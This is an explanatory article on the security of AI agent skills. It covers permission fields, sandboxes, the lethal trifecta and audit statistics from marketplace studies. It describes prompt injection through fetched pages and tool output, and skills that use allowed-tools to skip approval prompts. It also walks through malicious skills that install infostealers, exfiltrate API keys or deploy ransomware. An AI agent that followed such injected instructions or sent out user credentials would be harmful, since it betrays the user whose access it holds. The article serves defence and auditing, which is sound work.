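# Sandboxing and permission scoping for AI agent skills that need network access and language runtimes

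## Agent skills and the access they run with

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and data files, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command shell or a browser. Companies and individual developers write skills to give agents procedures that general training does not cover, such as how a particular team reviews code or how to extract tables from a PDF. Some skills contain only text, while others need internet access and a language runtime, the program that executes code in a given language, such as the Python interpreter.

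Sandboxing and permission scoping limit what a skill that needs network access and a language runtime can do. A sandbox restricts the files, processes and connections available to the code inside it. Permission scoping narrows the actions an agent may take, ideally to those the task requires. Both matter because a skill runs with whatever access the agent already has, which on a personal computer is often everything the user can reach.

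### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a bundle of files. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one of them, a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header of labelled fields, usually called the frontmatter. Two fields are required: a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body below the header contains instructions in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format.

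A skill has three optional directories alongside SKILL.md. The `scripts/` directory holds code for the agent to run, commonly in Python, Bash or JavaScript. The `references/` directory holds longer documentation, and `assets/` holds templates, images and lookup tables. Authors may add any other files.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the format, includes a representative SKILL.md for processing PDFs. Its body contains instructions to run a bundled Python script on the PDF, write the results to an output directory and, if the PDF is on a network, download it first. The skill therefore needs a Python runtime and, for PDFs on a network, a network connection, but its frontmatter, which contains a name and a description, mentions neither.

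An agent does not read all of this at once. The host application, meaning the program that runs the agent, offers it tools and decides which actions need approval, loads each skill in three stages:

1. **Metadata.** When a session starts, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill in front of the model, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
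2. **Instructions.** If the model judges that a description fits the task, it loads the whole body of that SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens.
3. **Resources.** The agent opens reference files, or runs scripts, only when the instructions point to them.

The arrangement saves space in the model's working context, so a user can keep dozens of skills installed without using much of it. It also affects security, because the model chooses a skill from its author's description before seeing anything else in the bundle. Li and colleagues point out that when the agent runs a bundled script, only the script's output enters the context. The agent therefore acts on the result without having read the code, unless something prompts it to open the file.

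A skill's instructions also stay in the model's context after the task that called for them ends. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers of host applications, advises exempting skill text from the pruning that hosts apply when a conversation grows too long. It also suggests letting the model read skill folders without a confirmation prompt each time. Both suggestions are sensible for usability, but they assume that the skill deserves trust. For skills that arrive inside a project's own files, the guide recommends that the host load them only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, because a freshly copied repository might come from anyone.

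### Where the format came from and who governs it

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, its coding agent. *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Code handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks developers had put thousands of them on GitHub and written loaders for rival agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, according to an update to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025).

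The standard was short and left a good deal open. The day after its publication, the software developer Simon Willison called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025). He also guessed that it would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation, which it did. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the foundation together as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*).

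Anthropic's announcement confirms the transfer and dates it to 22 October 2026. The company handed over the Agent Skills name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the agentskills.io domain. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag now lead a group of maintainers who work at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies but take part as individuals. Angie Jones, a vice president of the foundation, writes in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the project and that its licences are Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0.

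More than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format by then, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic reports one million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones traces both figures to a single registry, skills.sh, so they measure only that registry's traffic and do not show how many people or machines run skills.

Security governance for agent skills is at an early stage. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the specification had no version number at the time of the transfer, so a company building a host had no numbered release to claim conformance with. Anthropic has proposed versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but all three were still plans at that date. On the same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) took in OpenSandbox,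 a platform from Alibaba for running code in isolation, but the skills format does not require a host to use it or any other sandbox.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computers, a program gets its access from the account that starts it. If a user can open a folder of tax returns, so can every program the user launches. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of the account or session it runs in, not because someone granted it for the task. The opposing principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. A tool that extracts tables from a PDF needs to read one file and write to one output folder. With ambient authority, it can also read saved passwords and other projects, and send what it finds to any server the machine can contact.

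The best-known account of how this goes wrong is engineer Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy described as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a billing file up to date, so the system allowed the compiler to write to that file but refused ordinary users. According to UT Austin lecture slides titled *Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The system's access check worked as designed, allowing the write because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file.

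A deputy here is a program that has legitimate access and acts on someone else's behalf. It becomes a confused deputy when someone without that access gets the program to misuse it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the administrator, and a bare file name did not indicate which one applied.

Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", refers to a remedy now often called the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. If the compiler had required an already opened file instead of a name, a user who could not open the billing file could not have passed it to the compiler, so the compiler could not have made the mistake on that user's behalf.

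An agent acts on the user's behalf, takes instructions in ordinary language, and may have access to a shell, a browser and the user's logged-in accounts. Installing a skill lets its author direct how the agent uses that access, because the agent treats the skill's text as instructions. The session's operating-system privileges stay the same, so it can read the same files and reach the same servers as before.

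Li and colleagues formalize the gap between the actions a skill declares and those it can direct the agent to take. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let *D* be the subset that a given skill declares through its description and optional fields. The specification does not require *D* to be complete, and nothing obliges a host to confine the skill to it. The skill can therefore direct the agent to do anything in *A*, and the user grants access to the actions in *A* minus *D* without having been told about them.

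Li and colleagues call the mismatch a consent gap. The user approves a description, and perhaps the current text of SKILL.md. That trust then persists into later sessions, covers every kind of action, and extends to whatever the skill's author changes afterwards. This account seems to fit some hosts better than others. In Claude Code's Manual mode, many shell commands still prompt the user each time, so installing a skill there is far from blanket consent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this variation. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the local user's full privileges under Claude Code, which has since gained optional isolation modes. Whether a skill is safe therefore depends partly on the host.

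A skill can act through its instructions or through a bundled script, and the comparison with Hardy's compiler holds only for the instructions. When the body of SKILL.md leads an agent to open a file that the task does not call for, the agent is a confused deputy. It is worse off than the compiler because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as plain text. Databases solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that a value can never become a command. Li and colleagues find no equivalent separation in skills. A bundled script, once started, is an ordinary process with the account's access, and it can use that access without misleading the agent. Better judgement by the model helps with the instructions but does little about a script that is already running.

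Florencio Cano Gabarda, writing for Red Hat, says that under least privilege an agent should never have more permissions than the user who runs it, and ideally should have a smaller set derived from its task. An agent on a personal computer meets the first condition almost automatically, but the second is much harder because someone or something has to work out what the task needs.

### The "compatibility" and "allowed-tools" fields

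A SKILL.md file can include two optional fields that resemble a permission list, but neither limits the skill in Claude Code, the host whose behaviour Anthropic documents in most detail.

Authors can use the `compatibility` field, which holds up to 500 characters of free text, to describe what a skill needs from its environment. The Agent Skills specification gives examples such as "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet" and "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv" (uv installs Python packages). Its maintainers add that most skills do not need the field. Like the system requirements on a box of software, the field helps users find out why a skill fails on a machine that lacks something it needs, such as Python.

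The field has no effect on access, so a skill has the same network connection whether or not its author writes that it needs one. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code accepts the field but does not act on it. The model may never see it either, because most hosts that load skills through a dedicated tool remove the frontmatter and pass on only the body, according to the Agent Skills guide for developers. The format's own validation tool checks that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules, but not that it is true, and even an accurate declaration would not block any access.

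The `allowed-tools` field has more effect and is easier to misread. It lists tools that the specification describes as pre-approved to run. The specification's example covers all commands that begin with `git` or `jq`, plus the file-reading tool. The field is experimental, and support varies between hosts.

In Claude Code, a listed tool runs without a permission prompt during the turn in which the user or the model invokes the skill. This permission lapses when the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Anthropic states that the field does not restrict anything and that every other tool remains callable under the user's rules. A skill that lists only the file-reading tool can still direct the agent to use the shell, and the user may see a prompt for the shell command, just as if the field were empty.

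In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field can only reduce how often a human is asked for approval, although its name suggests that it restricts tools. Cano Gabarda recommends it as a way to limit the tools available to the agent, and so to reduce the damage from a malicious instruction, which is wrong for Claude Code but may be right elsewhere. The documentation for Brainwires, a software library for building agents, describes `allowed-tools` as a list that restricts which tools a skill can use while it runs. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read the field at all. The same line can therefore loosen the controls, tighten them or do nothing, depending on the host. A user who installs a skill on two platforms cannot rely on it, and neither can an auditor who doesn't know where the skill will run.

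Pre-approval qualifies the claim that a skill adds no privilege. It does not extend what the session could reach, but it lets the skill's author remove a person's chance to refuse. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access this way and advises reading the field in any repository before running Claude Code there.

Claude Code doesn't apply rules in a project's settings file that allow certain actions until the user accepts a dialog marking the folder as trusted, because such rules grant capability. An `allowed-tools` line in a project's skill has a similar effect for one turn, but it applies without that step, even in an automated run in a folder the user has never trusted. Organisations can prevent this with a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills.

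Claude Code also has a `disallowed-tools` field, which removes tools while a skill is active. The field is not part of the common standard, and because the skill's author writes it, it protects more against honest mistakes than against a dishonest author.

### Declaring, pre-approving, enforcing and confining

People discussing skills tend to use "permissions" to mean four different things. These differ in who sets them, what acts on them, and what happens when a skill attempts something outside them. The table shows how they work in Claude Code.

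| | Who sets it | What acts on it | What happens to an action outside it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Declared requirement (`compatibility`) | The skill's author | Nothing | It goes ahead under the session's other rules |
| Pre-approval (`allowed-tools`) | The skill's author | The host application, which skips the prompt for listed tools | The tool stays available and the usual rules apply |
| Enforced permission (allow, ask and deny rules) | The user or an administrator | The host application, before each tool call | The host refuses the call if a deny rule matches, and otherwise follows its approval settings |
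| Sandbox boundary | The user or an administrator | The operating system, while the code runs | The read, write or connection fails |

An enforced permission is a check outside the skill that can stop an action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A pre-approval in a skill cannot override a deny rule or an ask rule. Anthropic stresses in its permissions documentation that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change the rules. An instruction in SKILL.md such as "never contact outside servers" may well influence a cooperative model, but it doesn't restrict a script.

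According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its users, Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every program they start.

The difference between permission rules and a sandbox matters most for skills that need Python. Suppose a skill instructs the agent to run a bundled script, and the user has a rule denying `curl`, a common command for fetching web pages. The host compares its rules with the text of the command, which contains only the names of the interpreter and the script. If the script opens a connection from within Python, the `curl` rule doesn't match. A sandbox that permits no network connections would block the connection regardless of the command. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a deny rule on a shell command covers the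 form in which the agent usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which are restricted only by permission rules. When the sandbox is on with its default settings, most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if the user has asked for one on every shell command, because Claude Code relies on the sandbox boundary instead.

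Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin distinguish the boundary ("What can it touch?") from approval ("When must it ask?"). The `compatibility` field affects neither. In Claude Code, `allowed-tools` affects only approval, and it makes the agent ask less often. Permission rules cover both for the agent's tools, and a sandbox extends the boundary to the code those tools start.

Li and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a binding declaration. A host may confine a skill to a sandbox, they say, but neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the confinement is adequate, because the author does not have to state what the skill needs. They conclude that the fix is to change the specification itself.

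This argument is persuasive as a criticism of the format but probably too strong as a claim about defence. A user can often work out a reasonable boundary from the task, without consulting the skill's author. Extracting tables from a PDF already on the disk requires no network connection, whatever the SKILL.md says. If the skill fails in a sandbox without one, the user learns that it depends on access the task doesn't need. The argument is stronger when the task does involve the internet, because "access to the internet" in a `compatibility` line could mean a single weather service or any server in the world.

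## Why internet access and a Python runtime are enough to cause harm

A user who grants a skill internet access and a Python runtime lets it run any program and exchange any data with the outside world. These permissions set almost no limit by themselves because neither specifies a particular action. The request can still look modest, since simple tasks such as weather lookups, price checks and unit conversions need both.

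### Two general-purpose capabilities

A Python script may only multiply two numbers, but Python's standard library also has functions for opening files, starting other programs and connecting to servers. Python doesn't restrict which of these a script can use, so the script runs with the full ambient authority of the account that started it. In practice, a skill that requires Python therefore gets every permission that account has.

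Users can't judge the risk of granting an interpreter the way they can judge a phone permission. An app that asks for the camera gets only the camera, so a user who agrees has a fair idea of what could go wrong.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, calls the command shell a general capability because a skill that has one can largely reach the other capabilities the study measured, such as file access and network traffic. The same holds for Python, since a Python script can start a shell.

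A network connection carries data in both directions even when the task calls only for a download, because the request that fetches a page also sends data to the server. The reply may contain a number, a page of prose or a complete program, and the connection itself does not restrict which.

A skill with both internet access and a Python runtime can download a program that nobody reviewed and run it. Without a network, a script can read or damage files but cannot send them anywhere, and a reviewer who reads the whole bundle has seen all the code that came with it. A skill that has a network but no runtime can download a program but cannot run it. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of 19 attack vectors, includes entries on Python scripts, which run "with full system access", and on content from external addresses, which can change after installation. "Full system access"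 is slightly too strong, since on an ordinary personal computer the script gets the user's access and not an administrator's, but the user's access covers most of what a thief wants.

Some hosts provide a Python runtime without internet access. According to Anthropic's platform documentation, the sandbox on the Claude API has no network access and no way to install packages during a run. That setting is safe partly because it rules out tasks that need the network, such as looking up today's prices.

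### A currency converter and what it can reach

A hypothetical skill converts currencies. When a user asks how much 1,200 euros is in yen, a bundled Python script downloads the day's rate from one exchange-rate server, multiplies the amount by that rate, and writes the answer to one output file. The skill's author is honest, and the script does nothing else.

The table compares what the conversion needs with what the script can reach when the user runs it on a personal laptop without a sandbox.

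| Resource | What the conversion needs | What the script can reach by default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Files | One output file, plus the skill's own files | Nearly everything in the user's home directory, including documents, source code and other skills |
| Environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts) | No secrets | Every variable the session passes on, often including passwords and access keys for online services |
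| Stored credentials | None | Login keys and cloud tokens in any file the account can read |
| Other programs | The Python interpreter | Any program the account can start, including package installers and tools already logged in to a service |
| Servers | One exchange-rate server | Any server the computer can contact, including machines on the local network |

Snyk's *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown* gives much the same list: environment variables, local files, network connections and installed tools. Snyk sells security products for agents, but that matters little here because the list follows from how operating systems start programs. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) says that with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, the damage can extend to "basically your entire system" unless the user actively sandboxes it.

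The operating system still protects files that belong to other accounts, and some credential stores require a password or fingerprint before they release anything. But these barriers apply equally to every program the user runs, so they don't limit the script to the access it needs to convert currency.

Let *R* be the set of actions the skill can bring about in the session, each with its target, such as reading a particular file or contacting a particular server. Let *N* be the set of actions the task needs. The excess is *R* \ *N*, the actions in *R* that are not in *N*. For the currency converter, *N* has a handful of members, while *R* has too many to list.

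*N* depends on the task as well as the skill. *SkillScope* (2026), which proposes a way to enforce least privilege for skills, stresses that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate under one request and excessive under another. For example, reading a spreadsheet belongs to *N* when the user asks the converter to total the foreign expenses in it, but to the excess when the user asks only for the yen rate. The excess for a task *t* is therefore *R* \ *N*(*t*).

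*SkillScope* also considers altered runs of a skill, with one action removed and the rest of its logic preserved. This suggests a practical way to find the boundary of *N*, by blocking one action and checking whether the conversion still finishes. If the script opens the folder of login keys, but the user still gets the right number of yen when that folder is blocked, the conversion did not need the folder.

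The excess is what remains of *R* after subtracting what the task needs, while Li and colleagues' consent gap subtracts what the skill *declares*. Suppose the converter's author truthfully writes "Requires Python and access to the internet". Read literally, that line covers nearly everything in *R*, so the consent gap almost disappears while the excess stays the same. An honest but broad declaration can therefore close the consent gap without making the user any safer.

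Subtracting sets is the right place to begin, but it treats actions one at a time, and the actions that remain can still do harm in combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had permission to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages. Neither permission meant that the user had authorised sending the history to a recipient named in an injected instruction. The converter has a small version of the same problem, because its one necessary connection could carry more than a currency code.

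### Data, code and instructions

The harm a download can do depends on what acts on it. A currency converter skill, for example, might fetch an exchange rate, which its script parses; a Python package, which the runtime executes; and a page of instructions, which the agent follows.

A script that fetches an exchange rate looks for a number in an expected place in the server's reply and multiplies by it. A dishonest server can return a false rate, and the user may then pay too much for something, but the server can't make the script open a file as long as the script treats the reply strictly as data. Some file formats can run code when a program loads them, so if the script's author chooses one for the reply, a dishonest server may be able to run its own code through the script.

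The converter's script might rely on a currency library from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and any code in that library runs with the script's access. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI stole login tokens for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. The theft took place when Python started, which suggests that a script did not have to use the package to trigger it. Because the package was Microsoft's, developers could be exposed even if they used only well-known publishers.

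Li and colleagues distinguish two ways such code arrives. In one, a script names a package without fixing its version, and the runtime installs whichever version is current. In the other, the skill's instructions tell the agent to download code from an address and run it. Different parties control the two sources, and different safeguards apply, but the runtime executes the code the same way. Snyk adds that a package usually relies on other packages, each with its own maintainers. Even an honest author of a currency converter may therefore not know exactly whose code it runs.

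Fetched instructions can cause harm without a runtime. Suppose the converter's SKILL.md tells the agent to consult a web page for the procedure on rarely traded currencies. The page's text enters the model's context, and the agent acts on it with all of its tools, including any unrelated to currency. Anthropic's documentation warns that fetched content may contain malicious instructions, and that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something it depends on changes. The Hacker News (2026) advises defenders to assume that any external instruction an agent fetches runs with the agent's access.

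A server's reply can act as both data and instructions. If the converter's script prints the whole reply for the agent to summarise, any instruction hidden in it reaches the model as text. The script can prevent this by checking that it has received a plausible number and printing only that number, which takes the skill's author almost no extra work.

Bad data, fetched code and fetched instructions each need a different defence. A range check on the rate catches most bad data. A sandbox around Python limits what fetched code can access, however clever the code is. But fetched instructions could still lead the agent to use tools outside that sandbox, such as its file reader or email account.

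### The lethal trifecta

Fetched instructions can lead to data theft when an agent also has access to private data and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, where the third element is exposure to untrusted content, such as the fetched instructions.

Willison attributes the danger to models having no reliable way to separate instructions from data in what they read. If a page tells an agent to look up something private and send it to a stranger, the agent may therefore do it. The attack may not work every time, because models can behave differently from run to run, but an attacker can try many wordings.

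The theft has to go through three steps. Hostile text enters the context, the agent reads something private, and the agent sends it out. Every step depends on a different element of the trifecta, so removing any one of them breaks the path:

- An agent with no private data within reach may obey the hostile text, but it has nothing worth sending.
- An agent that reads only trusted text never receives the order.
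- An agent with no outbound channel may read the data but cannot deliver it.

An unsandboxed session gives the currency converter all three. The rate server's reply is untrusted content, the home directory contains private data, and the script or the agent can contact any server.

Which element to remove depends on the task. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison wrote in June 2026 that the outbound channel is by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. That seems right for a general assistant, which is of little use without access to the user's documents. The converter, however, needs no private data, so a user can hide the home directory from it without losing anything. Its outbound channel can be restricted to one server but not removed, because the converter gets its rate from that server.

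Outbound channels are also easy to underestimate. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send information out, whether by calling a service, loading an image, or providing a link for the user to click. Snyk adds email and posts to legitimate services. An agent that can send email could therefore still leak information even if Python's connections were blocked.

The trifecta describes an agent that someone has misled. A malicious script doesn't have to mislead the agent, so it needs only private data and an outbound channel. In August 2026, Willison raised a related doubt about Claude Code's auto mode, in which the software decides whether an action may proceed without asking the user. A third-party package could come with ordinary-looking setup steps, one of which runs a second package that steals data. The agent would be approving a routine command, and Willison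 could not see how any version of auto mode would protect the user.

A skill can also cause harm without sending private data off the computer. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato CTRL, a security research group, built a skill presented as a GIF converter. It downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypted the user's files. The attack needed a network connection to download the ransomware, a runtime to start it, and write access to the files.

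Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a design guideline that builds on Willison's idea, covers this case better. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of three properties in a session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in content that a model reads). The three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deleting or overwriting files.

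Untrusted text can outlast the session that fetched it, so a new session without web access may still contain text from a web page fetched earlier. *Scan Before You Install* describes a test in which a hostile directive came from a GitHub issue that the agent had retrieved earlier and returned to the context through stored conversation history. It also mentions a case in which content fetched during installation became standing instructions for later sessions.

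### Two skills from early 2026

Two published cases from the first week of February 2026 show how internet access and a Python runtime can be used to cause harm. Both concern ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

In *From magic to malware*, written for the password-manager company 1Password, Meller (2026) examined what was then ClawHub's most downloaded skill, a Twitter tool with a normal-looking description. Its setup instructions listed an extra component as a requirement, and following them installed malware on the user's Mac. Meller submitted the final program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which flagged it as an infostealer. Infostealers collect browser sessions, saved passwords, developer tokens, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and cloud credentials.

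The attack worked because the computer could contact a server unrelated to Twitter and run a newly downloaded program under the user's own account. That account had access to everything the malware was built to steal. A skill that posts to Twitter needs only Twitter's servers and a login for one Twitter account. Restricting the network to those servers would have blocked the download, and a sandbox that hid the home directory would have left the malware little to steal.

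Those limits would have helped only if the installation happened inside them. Meller warns that an agent that cannot run commands can still do damage by describing a malicious prerequisite as the standard step and encouraging the user to carry it out by hand. If the user does so in an ordinary terminal, the commands run outside the agent's sandbox.

The other case was a weather skill named rankaj. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) found that the skill did its stated job of fetching real forecasts from the weather service Open-Meteo. It also read the file where OpenClaw users typically keep access keys for AI providers and other platforms, and sent the contents to an outside server along with the weather data. Whoever received the keys could spend the user's paid credit and use the accounts. A user who tested the skill would have seen a correct forecast, and VirusTotal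 notes that the traffic looked like a standard exchange with a web service.

Blocking either rankaj's read access to one file or its connection to a server that the forecast did not require would have stopped the theft. The skill was written in JavaScript, but Python would have made no difference because both runtimes act with the account's access. The code for the theft was in rankaj's own bundled script, so the skill did not need to fetch any code or mislead the model. The Twitter skill's harmful program, by contrast, came from elsewhere. A careful reader of rankaj's files could have found the theft before installing the skill.

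Neither Meller nor VirusTotal counts the victims, so the two cases show what the access permitted but not how much anyone stole. The problem has continued. On 30 November 2026, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* reported fake skills and plugins aimed at developers.

### Most skills with this access are benign

A request for network access and a runtime is only a weak warning sign on its own, because ordinary skills also need both. PromptArmor, a security vendor, counted 1,046,413 skills and found that 52.1% of them used an external address or package.

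Pandey and colleagues measured capability and apparent malice separately in the same 6,309 skills. They found at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reaching the network, in 4,431 skills. Only 338 of the 6,309 were judged suspicious or malicious. Even if all 338 had an elevated capability, more than 92% of the skills with one were judged benign. The researchers also had people read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full, and they found no threat that the automated scan had missed.

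The researchers found the trifecta in 628 of the skills and observed no leakage from it. This is only mildly reassuring, because they ran most skills only once, and a single run exercises few of the things a skill can do. The result fits the idea that the trifecta indicates that an attack is possible, not that one is under way.

Studies that counted only confirmed malicious skills found smaller shares, well under 1%. According to Pandey and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among the 98,380 skills it collected. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among 150,108. These counts are minimums, because the researchers checked only the skills that an earlier filter had picked out, either by hand or by running them. The 338 in *Beyond Maliciousness* is probably too high, because it relies on scores from a language model and the largest group of flagged skills consisted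 of openly offensive security tools, which have legitimate users.

Both malicious and harmless skills fetch and run outside code, so this capability alone reveals little about intent. *ClawdPwned*, a study of OpenClaw skills, found the pattern in 69.6% of the malicious ones. *MalSkills* first flagged 620 skills, but manual review cleared 220 of them, many of which installed software from a remote address or used credentials to reach a remote service. A marketplace that banned the pattern would lose a good deal of legitimate software along with the malware.

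A low rate of malicious skills does not limit what any one skill can access, though. VirusTotal distinguishes intentionally malicious skills from what sounds like a larger group of careless ones, which execute commands unsafely, have excessive permissions or contain hard-coded secrets. A benign currency converter that installs a package without pinning its version has the same access as a malicious one, and it becomes dangerous once someone tampers with the package.

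Given these figures, it makes more sense to limit each skill's access than to refuse every skill that needs a network and a runtime. Limits would barely affect the converter, because it uses only one server and one output file. They would hinder a research skill more, because it must open whatever pages a search returns and so needs access to most of the public web.

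## Auditing what a skill can do against what it declares

A permission audit compares what a skill can do with what its author declares and what its task needs. A malware scan checks only whether the skill is malicious. A skill that isn't malicious can still do badly in the audit, for example because it reads a whole folder to find one file. The audit also lists the files, programs and servers the skill uses, which the user needs to know to limit the skill to the access its task requires.

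Few authors supply such a list, and those who do often get it wrong. Automated tools can build one from the bundle, but they disagree with each other a good deal. Inspecting a skill before installation also cannot cover content it downloads later.

### The steps of an audit

Pandey and colleagues used a procedure for auditing skills in bulk, and much the same steps work for a user with one skill to check:

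1. Read every file in the bundle, including files that SKILL.md never mentions. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, although no skill file refers to it. They had a language model read each bundle and added fixed checks for hard-coded secrets, commands that download an installer and run it at once, invisible characters, and compiled programs that a reader cannot inspect as text.
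2. List the capabilities for which the bundle contains evidence, such as running shell commands, reading credentials or sending traffic out of the environment (egress). Note the line that supports each one.
3. Look up the packages, repositories and accounts that the skill refers to, and check whether it fixes their versions. A successful lookup proves only that a package exists. A lookalike that an attacker has registered exists too.
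4. Detonate the skill, which means running it in an instrumented sandbox and recording the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. Run the same agent without the skill as well, to see which actions come from the agent itself.
5. Compare the capabilities with the declaration.
6. Pick out dangerous combinations, such as credential access together with egress, and have a person read those skills.

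The fifth step compares the set *C* of capabilities that the auditor infers from the bundle with the set *D* of capabilities that the author declares. The declaration understates the skill's capabilities if *C* \ *D* is non-empty and overstates them if *D* \ *C* is non-empty, and the same declaration can do both.

For the currency converter, reading the bundle would reveal one connection, one output file and a currency library with no fixed version. Detonation would show the script contacting the exchange-rate server and leaving the user's documents alone. The auditor would then know that the converter needs only one server and that its library could change at any time, neither of which appears in the declaration "Requires Python and access to the internet".

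The first step has to cover instructions and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions required the agent to back up each presentation after editing it. The backup script uploaded the file to an outside server. Neither the instruction nor the script is alarming alone, since many workflows make backups and many scripts upload files. Only a reviewer who connects the two will see that editing a private presentation sends a copy to that server.

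### What 6,309 skills could do

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills between 28 July and 25 August 2026. Of these, 3,947 came from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They favoured skills of middling popularity, leaving out the most popular ones, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody installs. Their percentages therefore describe this sample and not either marketplace as a whole. One publisher contributed 266 of the skills, which makes the sample less varied.

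Claude Haiku 4.5 read most of the bundles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the other 518. An agent running on Haiku 4.5 then detonated all but three of the skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from a different company, assessed the records of most of these runs. Earlier studies of agent skills had detonated only those that already looked suspicious. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly every skill, so they could also measure what ordinary skills do.

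| What the researchers found | Share of the 6,309 skills |
| :- | :- |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |
| Shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Network egress | 31% |
| Credential access | 13% |
| Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel (the lethal trifecta) | 10% (628 skills) |
| Credential access together with egress | 6% (397 skills) |
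| A verdict of suspicious or malicious | 5.4% (338 skills) |

This table lists a capability if the bundle contains evidence for the action, whether or not anyone saw it happen. In the test runs, Pandey and colleagues recorded a shell command for only 518 skills, about one in twelve, because a single run uses only a small part of a skill.

The researchers also scored each skill's exposure, meaning how far its capabilities reach and how much features such as autonomy and memory extend them. They rated 1,621 skills high or critical, and 1,306 of those had a benign verdict. A marketplace that screened only for malice would therefore pass about four-fifths of the skills that could do the most damage if misused. On both marketplaces, the more popular groups contained a larger share of skills with notable exposure, probably because popular skills do more.

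Pandey and colleagues recommend using combinations of capabilities to decide which skills a person should read. Half the skills in the sample can run shell commands, too many to read closely, but a marketplace could have people read the 397 that combine credential access with egress. A skill that posts to a user's calendar needs both, and a reviewer can check whether it sends the credential anywhere else.

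### Most authors declare nothing

The `allowed-tools` field is the format's closest equivalent to a permission list, although in Claude Code it pre-approves tools and restricts nothing. Of the 6,061 skills whose frontmatter Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tool. For the rest, an auditor can compare the bundle only with the skill author's prose.

The researchers then compared the 770 lists with the bundles, using five classes of capability that both could express. Of these lists, 457 (59%) left out something the bundle could do, and 304 (39%) included something for which the bundle gave no evidence. Both counts include the 157 lists that had both faults. Only 166 lists (22%) matched. Skill authors tended to leave out shell commands and network egress, and to list file reading that the skill did not need. The comparison excludes credentials and environment variables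 because the field cannot express them.

Calling some of these lists "understated" is slightly unfair. The field pre-approves tools, so a skill's author may leave out the shell to let the user approve each command. The omission misleads only someone who assumes the list is complete. An overstated list affects a session more, as Pandey and colleagues recognise, because it can remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The 304 overstated lists may therefore matter more to users than the 457 understated ones, although the understated ones are better evidence that an auditor cannot rely on the field.

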